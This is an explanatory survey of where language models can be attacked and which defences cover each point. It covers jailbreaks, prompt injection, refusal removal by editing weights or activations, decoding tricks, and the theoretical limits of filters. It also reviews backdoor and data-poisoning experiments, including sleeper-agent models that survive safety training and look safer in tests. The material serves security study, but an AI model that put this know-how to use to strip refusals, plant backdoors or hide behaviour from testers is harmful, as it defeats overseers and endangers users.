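# Where a Language Model Can Be Attacked, and Which Defences Cover Each Point

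## Where a language model can be changed, and what it means for a defence to cover a point

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that browse the web or send email all use this loop. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Some people try to get round these refusals or make a model act against its user.

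Someone can change what a language model does at six intervention points: the training data, the weights, add-on adapters, the activations, the decoding step and the prompt. Defences also act at particular points, and one that works at the prompt may give no protection against someone who can edit the weights.

### One request, from training data to answer

Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot whether the museum opens on Mondays. The answer depends partly on how the model was trained. A developer collects a very large body of text, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts that text well. After training, the data influences the model only through the weights. Anyone who changes the training data beforehand therefore changes the resulting model. The change can be harmless, as when a developer adds more Finnish text so that the chatbot will serve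 Finnish visitors better.

Safety training follows the main training run and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, can then change the weights again. For example, the museum might fine-tune the model on its own past replies to visitors.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a program loads on top of the originals. The usual kind is named after *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced it. During the school holidays, the museum could load one that makes the answers suit children, then remove it in September. Adapters are cheap to make and common. *S-LoRA* (2023), which describes a way to serve thousands of them from one base model, put the number that already existed at hundreds of thousands.

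When the visitor's question arrives, the museum's software puts its own text in front of it, with the opening hours and a request to answer in two sentences. It may also add a page fetched from the museum's website. All of this text, split into tokens, is the prompt. The request for two sentences is a harmless change at the prompt. Instructions and information are mixed together in the prompt, and nothing reliably separates them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this mixing.

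The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. They last only while the model processes the text, but whoever runs the software can alter them during that time, which researchers call steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies a harmless case, in which altering the activations changes the language the model answers in without changing the weights.

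The last layer gives every token a score, and decoding uses these scores to choose a token. The museum might set decoding to always choose the most likely token, so that two visitors who ask the same question get the same answer. Finally, a filter, which is a separate check on the text, may inspect the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the visitor. The filter can block either one, but it changes nothing inside the model.

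### The same path in symbols

Write the model as

p(y | x; W + D)

where x is the text so far, W the weights, D the adapter and y the next token. With no adapter loaded, D is zero. The formula gives one probability for each possible y. A decoding rule, g, picks a token from these probabilities, the program appends the token to x, and the calculation starts over. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, describe generation in the same way, as a function from a text to a distribution whose output the program feeds back as input. Training data does not appear in the formula, because it has already done its work in W.

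Activations sit between x and p. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the step that most parts of a layer perform,

h′ = Wh + b

where h is the list of activations coming in, h′ the list going out, W this layer's share of the weights and b a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds. (Simple non-linear steps come in between.) Three kinds of intervention then differ by one term each:

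- Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, and may change b as well.
- A LoRA adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W.
- Steering leaves W alone and adds a vector: h′ = Wh + b + mv, where v is a direction and m sets how hard to push.

An adapter is small because B and A are thin. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. A developer can also add BA into W and store only the sum, as *LoRA* suggests for speed. Anyone who receives the model then gets a single set of weights, with no separate adapter file to inspect.

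A change to the weights acts on h, so its effect depends on the input, while a plain steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input is. Suppose activations have two entries, and an adapter BA adds the second entry of h to the first entry of the output. The adapter changes nothing when h is (3, 0), but adds 3 to the first entry when h is (0, 3). A real adapter is far larger, but in the same way a model with altered weights can behave normally on most texts and differently on a few. The points where a model can be changed also overlap. As Xu and colleagues note, the vector mv can be added to b, so someone who can edit weights can make a steering effect permanent.

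Decoding is the easiest point to work through by hand. Suppose the museum is closed on Mondays and the model puts all its probability for the first token of the answer on three candidates. The table shows how three changes to g affect the candidates.

| First token | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Score of "Yes" raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.415 | 0.330 |
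| Yes | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Usually | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.263 | 0.132 |

Temperature is a constant by which the program divides all the scores before converting them to probabilities. Lower values concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. The last column uses a logit bias, which adds a constant to the score of one chosen token. Adding 1 multiplies that token's weight by about 2.72 before the program rescales the weights to sum to one. If g always takes the most likely token, the answer starts with "No" in the first three columns and "Yes" in the last. The error then grows, because "Yes" is now part of x and the model continues a sentence that begins that way. W, D and the visitor's question are the same in all four columns.

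Prefilling is a blunter way to achieve the same result. Someone writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. In the formula, these words enter through x, as a prompt does, but they replace the first choices g would have made. Both tricks matter for safety training because the conversion from scores to probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Even when a refusal is by far the most likely opening, a different rule can still pick another opening.

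### Who can reach which point

Most people can reach only part of this path, and how much depends on how the developer offers the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, lists the usual arrangements in order of openness. Some models are used only inside the company. Others are offered as a finished application or through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests. Some APIs also accept fine-tuning jobs. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are the most open, because anyone can download the weights and run them. The term "open-weight" refers only to the weights, and most of these developers don't release their training data or code.

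Seven kinds of attacker follow from these arrangements.

| | Training data | Weights | Adapters | Activations | Decoding | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | no | no | no | no | no | own |
| Author of a web page | if a developer collects it | no | no | no | no | other people's |
| Developer with an API | no | no | no | no | some settings | yes |
| Fine-tuning customer | own examples | through the provider | through the provider | no | some settings | yes |
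| Data contributor | a share | no | no | no | no | no |
| Thief of weights | new data only | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | new data only | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A chat user can only type into a text box. The typical attack from there is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what safety training taught it to refuse. The author of a web page can attack a model without talking to it, because when someone else's assistant opens the page, its contents enter that person's prompt. In a prompt injection, the model reads instructions hidden in such content and follows them as if they came from its user or developer. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor whose product page gets shopping agents to buy a more expensive item. Not everyone uses these terms in the same way, and names for individual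 attacks are even less consistent. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found one attack under 29 names.

If a developer's crawler later collects the page for training, the page's author also becomes a data contributor, but does not know whether or when this will happen. Chat users can become contributors too, because some companies train on what users submit. A contributor can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal state the aim as two conditions. The altered model must give the ordinary answer on ordinary input and the attacker's answer on input with the trigger. The first condition makes backdoors hard to find, because a test that does not contain the trigger will show nothing wrong.

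A developer with an API writes the whole prompt, including the standing instructions that a chat user never sees, and can often adjust decoding. Vassilev and colleagues give temperature and logit bias as examples, and note that some services also return token probabilities. Some providers also let the developer prefill the start of the model's reply. A fine-tuning customer submits examples, which the provider uses to train a private copy of the model or an adapter. This lets the customer change the weights without seeing them, though the provider can screen the examples and test the result before releasing it to the customer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating weight changes as a threat only to open-weight models, on the ground that users of closed models cannot access the weights.

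People who steal a model's weights and people who download published weights have the same technical access. Both run the model on their own machines with their own software, so they control every point after the original training. They cannot undo that training, but they can train the model further. The two cases differ in what the developer could prepare for. A company that publishes weights knows that strangers will alter them and can train the model with this in mind. A company whose model is stolen may have meant to keep it behind filters and account checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that closed models are on average more capable than open ones.

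Zingg and colleagues list other attackers who matter less often but have deep access. An insider at the developer may be able to alter data, training code or weights, but has to get the changes past colleagues' reviews. A redistributor alters a downloaded model and republishes it under the original name, and the victim is whoever downloads it next. Comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint) with the developer's would expose the swap, but not everyone does this. The developer may also be the attacker. An attacker can also move between rows of the table. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes one who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting actions to gain more access.

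Attackers differ in what they can see as well as in what they can change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only the model's output text, those who also see the scores, and those who see the weights and everything the model computes. All three may send only a prompt, but an attacker who sees the weights can calculate which prompt to send. Vassilev and colleagues report that prompts found this way on an open-weight model sometimes work on closed ones.

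### The families of defence

Data filtering removes text on dangerous subjects before training, so that W is never trained on it. Safety training changes W so that the model is likely to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning also works on a finished model, but it aims to remove knowledge or a skill, whereas safety training only teaches the model to refuse to use it. Tamper-resistant training aims to find weights that are hard to return to harmful use by tampering, which means changing the weights or activations rather than the input. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such methods, reports that researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past several years. Input and output filters, also called classifiers or guardrails, block harmful text entering or leaving the model. Limits on API settings reduce the customer's control over g, for instance by disallowing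 prefilled answers. Weight security aims to stop people from stealing or altering the weight files.

Where a defence acts does not determine which points it protects. Data filtering acts on the training data, but much of the interest in it comes from people worried about attacks on the weights, because someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it for a dangerous skill has a harder job if the model never learned that skill. Filters applied while the model is in use can do a good deal about prompts, but they cannot prevent changes to the weights, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes of two widely used ones.

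### Coverage

A defence covers a point if it still works when an attacker who knows of it may act at that point. More exactly, let C be the set of all changes that a given attacker could make at the point. The defence covers the point against that attacker if, for every change c in C,

Pr(harmful behaviour | c) ≤ ε

where ε is the failure rate one is prepared to accept.

Coverage is hard to establish mainly because of the words "for every". Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try every prompt. The worst behaviour a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. A single reliable attack can show that a defence does not cover a point, but a failed attack is evidence of coverage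 only to the extent that the search was thorough.

This is also why the attacker in the definition knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues fitted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used fixed lists of old attacks or generic search programs, so they did not measure coverage.

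The same defence can hold at one point and fail at another, so a claim of coverage should specify the point. Che and colleagues tested models after unlearning. For several unlearning methods, prompts recovered almost none of the removed knowledge, but fine-tuning could undo even leading methods within 16 steps.

A claim that a defence covers a point must also name an attacker, because the same defence can work against one attacker and fail against another. An output filter may cover prompts against a chat user, but someone who has downloaded the model can type in the same prompt and run the model without the filter. Similarly, a provider that screens fine-tuning examples and tests each finished model may cover the weights against its customers, but these measures do nothing to stop a thief. The claim should also state the attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues decline to call a defence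 secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That seems right for judging the defence itself, though a museum that only needs to guard against casual visitors could reasonably accept a weaker one.

A developer who releases a model's weights can no longer choose which attackers to defend against. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them, and the attacker who matters may not appear for years. Zingg and colleagues conclude that before releasing such a model, a developer has to check it on the assumption that an adversary will tamper with it.

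## What mathematical results say about defences at each point

Some changes made at one of the six intervention points have an exact counterpart at another, and a few lines of algebra are enough to identify them.

### The same change at different points

An adapter merges into the weights exactly:

Wh + kB(Ah) = (W + kBA)h = W′h

Here k is a fixed scale that *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) includes and simpler accounts omit. The two sides are equal for every input, so no test of the model's answers can reveal whether someone loaded an adapter or stored W′. Conversely, any change to W can be written as a product BA if B and A are wide enough, and *LoRA* notes that full-width adapters on every matrix, with trained biases, come close to full fine-tuning.

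Xu and colleagues note that a steering vector can also be added to a layer's bias, but this works only if the vector is the same for every token and the layer has a bias, which some models lack. Steering that switches on only under some condition cannot be added to the bias this way.

Removing a direction takes one more step. Let r be a vector of length one. The number rᵀx measures how far a list of activations x points along r, so x − r(rᵀx), or (I − rrᵀ)x, is x with that part taken out. (I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.) If x came from a matrix of weights, x = Wh, then

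(I − rrᵀ)(Wh) = ((I − rrᵀ)W)h

Removing a direction r from a layer's output while the model runs has the same effect as removing it from the layer's weights beforehand. Suppose r = (1, 0), W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]] and the input is (1, 1). The layer's output is (3, 3), and removing r leaves (0, 3). Replacing W with (I − rrᵀ)W, which is [[0, 0], [0, 3]], gives (0, 3) directly from the same input. An adapter, which adds BA to W, can make the same change to the weights. If B is the column (−1, 0) and A is the row (2, 1), then BA is [[−2, −1], [0, 0]], and W + BA is [[0, 0], [0, 3]].

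In a real model, every layer adds its output to a running total, so the editor has to remove r from every matrix that writes to that total. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) list what has to be edited: the matrices that turn tokens and positions into vectors, the output matrices of both parts of each layer, and any output biases. If none of these contributes anything along r, the total has no component along r. The direction that Arditi and colleagues removed this way controls refusals in 13 open-weight chat models.

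A defence that checks only one point can therefore miss the same change made at another. For example, a site that hosts models might scan adapter files for edits that disable refusals, but an uploader can avoid the scan by merging the adapter into the weights first. Similarly, a company might check every morning that the hash of its weight file matches the developer's, but someone who controls the software that runs the model can remove r from the activations at runtime without changing the hash.

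By contrast, if a defence trained into the model, such as tamper-resistant training, held against every change to the weights, it would also hold against every adapter that merges into them and against both activation edits above, because a change to the weights could produce the same model. But a model that withstands thin adapters may still be vulnerable to full fine-tuning.

### What prompts and weights can express

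An ordinary prompt is made of tokens. A soft prompt puts freely chosen vectors where the tokens' vectors would go, and a prefix puts such vectors in at every layer. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that every ordinary prompt is also a soft prompt and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but some prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt and some soft prompts have no equivalent ordinary prompt. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can supply all three kinds, but a chat user can supply only ordinary prompts.

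What a prefix can do depends on attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head divides a total of 1 among the tokens so far and outputs a weighted average. If a prefix of one vector s takes a share a, the head's output changes from t to

t′ = aVs + (1 − a)t

where V is the matrix that prepares vectors for averaging. The prefix pulls every output towards the same point, Vs, and the text affects only how hard it pulls. It cannot reorder the remaining shares. If a head gave three words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half, the words are left with 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. New weights could put the third word first.

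Petrov and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix reached 0%. When they trained a model on four tasks at once, prefixes could select any one of the tasks with at least 90% accuracy. They concluded that prompts and prefixes bring out or combine skills the model already has, but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

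Their claim that prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning needs qualifying, because for a single attention head each method can do something the other cannot. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a prefix cannot in general be merged into a head's weights. For example, when the text is a single token, a head without a prefix gives that token all its attention, so the output is a linear function of the token's vector whatever the weights are. With a prefix, the share a varies non-linearly with the token, and no choice of weights for that head can reproduce this.

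A few months later, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict their first. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function. A transformer (the usual design of language models) can do the same for functions from sequences to sequences if its depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

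Both results hold because they are about different models. The 2023 limits apply to a model already trained for some other purpose. The 2024 theorem establishes that there are weights for which a prefix can make the model approximate any continuous function. In such a model, the prefix works as a lookup table. Suppose the target function gives 5 at input 1 and 9 at input 2. One prefix vector stores the 5 and attracts attention from inputs near 1, and another does the same for the 9 and inputs near 2. An input of 1.5 attends to both equally, so the output is 7. More vectors give a finer table. The prefix still cannot reorder the attention among the words of the text, but this no longer matters if nearly all the attention goes to the prefix.

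Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that soft prompts can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. The approximation involves a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the layer. A many-layered language model is still very different from this single layer. Researchers also disagree about how much the 2023 limit explains in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in large models considerably and still performed badly, so something else must be limiting their performance. The two findings are compatible, since a prefix in one layer can alter what the next layer attends to.

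Neither universality theorem covers text that a user could type. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, left the discrete case open. This case is harder because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but the three possible one-token prompts can select at most three of them. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using text prompts of reasonable (polynomial) length. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues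 limit the prompt's length and require a set level of accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly in every case. This does little to protect a model, because an attacker needs only a prompt that works, not the best one, and can search for it with methods that lack such a guarantee, as Nasr and colleagues did against the 12 defences they tested.

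The limits on what prompts can do give some support to defences that remove skills. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model should perform. For some new tasks, no prompt is enough and the weights must change. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that, after unlearning, fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompts could not. But no theorem guarantees that a skill is out of reach of prompts in a particular large model, and proving one would be hard without knowing what the model's weights already contain.

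### Safety training against prompts

Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely without making them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a prompt can undo this. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one and α the small weight that training has left on the bad one. A behaviour score runs from −1 to +1. Wolf and colleagues assume that P₋ scores at or below some negative number γ on average after any prompt, and that the two components are distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by at least β on average, measured as a logarithm of the odds. They then prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that it needs only about

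(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences. The prompt consists of text typical of P₋, and each sentence is further evidence that the rest of the text comes from P₋ too.

The prompts can be short. For models in Meta's LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ln(1/α) = 20 (α of about two in a billion), β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, which rounds up to three sentences. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than half a sentence to the prompt an attacker needs. A standing instruction to behave well helps more, because the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

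The theorem requires the mixture to contain a component that stays bad and that a prompt can single out. The abstract states a weaker condition, that the behaviour has a finite probability of appearing. A model that writes each sentence independently of the ones before, and produces a harmful one once in a million, meets the abstract's condition, but no prompt can raise that probability. Wolf and colleagues leave open how far real models have the structure the theorem requires. Since nobody knows how to extract the components, they used fine-tuned models as stand-ins. These behaved roughly as the theory predicts, which gives the assumption some support, though only for the few behaviours they tried.

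The theorem is about a model with fixed weights and no filter. It does not apply if training removes the bad component entirely (α = 0). A strict limit on prompt length could also block the attack. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may both lower α and raise β. They measured a β about five times higher after safety training than before. If this holds generally, rarer bad behaviour would not necessarily take a longer prompt to bring out.

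### Filters on questions and answers

Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a filter outside the model, but such a filter has other limits. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered filters that judge an output by its meaning. They start with Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that has to recognise all malicious code faces this problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because their inputs, outputs and memory are finite.

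Their second theorem does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to decode the result, and that an encoded forbidden text counts as forbidden. Some code turns a forbidden text into a permitted output such as "The museum opens at ten", so a filter that has no information about which codes the user has must block that sentence too. The same argument applies to every other output, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

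In the proof, the code is chosen with both texts already known. Glukhov and colleagues say that a real attacker, who must choose a code before seeing the answer, would have to use a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text looks strange, and a provider could block whatever its filter cannot read, though this would inconvenience some honest users. The instruction to encode also has to pass through the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues do not prove that filtering inputs is impossible. Their other objection seems harder to answer in practice. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, so each output is acceptable on its own. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. A museum could go further and let its chatbot return only answers from an approved list, but few general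 assistants could work like that.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to extend the limits to input filters. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices between words. They replace those choices with an encrypted harmful request, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads like any other. They then construct a model that recovers the choices from the text, solves a time-lock puzzle (a calculation with a set number of steps and no shortcut) to obtain the key, and carries out the request. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot finish the puzzle. If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, no such filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

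Ball and colleagues also prove that even much more powerful filters fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key, which amounts to the model having a backdoor. A further theorem covers output filters, including ones with more computing time than the model, but its proof also constructs the standard for what counts as harmful.

No known deployed model decodes hidden requests in this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that their construction may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars. This is a fair reason to take the construction seriously, but it does not support their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems prove that models exist for which such filters fail, but a provider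 needs to know whether they fail for its own model. The theorems also do not rule out effective filters that read the model's activations, and the input theorem does not rule out effective filters that are about as powerful as the model itself. Ball and colleagues doubt that filters this powerful would be useful, since anyone who had one and trusted it could use it in place of the model.

A proof can show that a defence belongs at a different point. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define security as a game whose rules specify what the attacker may do, such as seeing the model, inserting training data or inserting text into prompts. They prove that current ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with the system doing its job when nobody is attacking it, because useful answers reveal what the model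 learned. They propose keeping private data out of training, or fine-tuning a model on it and showing the outputs only to people with permission.

### Backdoors and the limits of inspection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible for someone who receives a finished model to find a backdoor by examining it. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan decisions. The firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that gets any loan approved.

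"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a model. The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model gives a different answer when the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model will not find an input on which it differs from the original, but the guarantee does not extend to someone who reads the weights. The second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof for this method covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and relies on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems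 are hard.

Later papers extend the result to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but relies on a cryptographic method for making programs unreadable, which is far too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this criticism and constructs backdoors in deep networks that even unlimited computing power would not reveal. It also faults Goldwasser and colleagues for not asking how much the secret key helps an attacker, who can sometimes find equally damaging inputs without it. These results rule out an inspection method that works for every model, but they don't show that the backdoors people actually plant in language models are undetectable.

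A customer can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the customer supplied. This works when the customer is buying only computing power, but not when the trainer also chooses the method. Adding noise to inputs can help if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes are. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

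If the attacker poisons the training data instead, the defender can search the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about what clean data looks like, a trigger is just another feature. They support this with examples from image recognition, not a formal theorem. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set. After training, adding a hat to other pictures pushed the model towards answering "cat". Every altered training picture was plausible and had the right label. Tennis balls had a similar effect in a standard image collection that nobody had tampered with.

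Every method for finding poisoned data depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's activations, and others that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one whose examples change the model most when added to training, and under that assumption they can guarantee detection. Their method may miss a weaker trigger, but in that case the clean data already contains a feature that would have made a better backdoor.

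## Experiments on training data

Training treats every document in the data the same way, whoever wrote it. For each token y that follows a text x, the training program changes the weights W slightly to raise p(y | x; W). Suppose an attacker publishes pages in which a made-up word always comes before nonsense. Training on each page makes nonsense a little more likely after that word. Ordinary pages hardly ever contain the word, so they do little to undo the change, and they keep the model writing normally the rest of the time. The model now has a backdoor, although the attacker never accessed the developer's computers.

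Researchers call tampering with a model's training data "data poisoning". How hard it is depends on which stage of training the attacker targets. Pretraining, the main training run, uses text that developers collect mostly from the public web, so an attacker only has to publish something there. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but developers often get it from outside contractors, and an attacker could be one of them.

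### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. If a backdoor needed 0.1% of the data, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents matters instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor was designed to be harmless, making the model write gibberish after the trigger.

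Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. At the standard ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. One used a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, however much clean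 data comes in between.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies by behaviour, though. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned models that act as software agents and found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, but they helped hide it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

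The 250-document result shows that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model or its training data, but not that 250 documents can teach a model any behaviour the attacker wants. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues tested a harmful backdoor only in fine-tuning. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

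### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known test of whether safety training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which deliberately trained backdoors into models and then applied ordinary safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests than it was.

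More recent results are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set, or about 90 examples. Before any further training, the models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer, then brought that rate close to zero in all four models they tested.

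But the backdoor was only dormant, and the attack succeeded again when the attacker also poisoned a small part of the preference data. With one common training method, poisoning had almost no effect unless the attacker poisoned both stages. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both are safe.

Clean training may have worked here and not in *Sleeper Agents* because Sanderson and colleagues gave their attacker only a small share of the examples, whereas Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole process of putting the backdoor in. Another possible reason is that the clean preference data dealt with harmful requests, which the backdoor also affected.

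Unlike the previous two experiments, the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) put the poison into pretraining data. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to cause harm by making the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the final agent ran such a command at least once in 32 attempts.

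| Model size (parameters) | Trigger already present in the user's request | Trigger planted in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived three stages of clean training and was stronger in larger models. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and they never produced the malicious command on ordinary computer tasks. Poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison that imitated chatbot conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a false fact from the prose, and that clean training never corrects it because it doesn't cover the subject.

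This answers part of what the 2025 study left open, but also shows that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack. At the 0.1% rate, the data contained about half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the weaker type of trigger. The 1.4% is imprecise because it comes from a single training run, and a run with more poison scored lower. Still, a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need far more poison than gibberish does.

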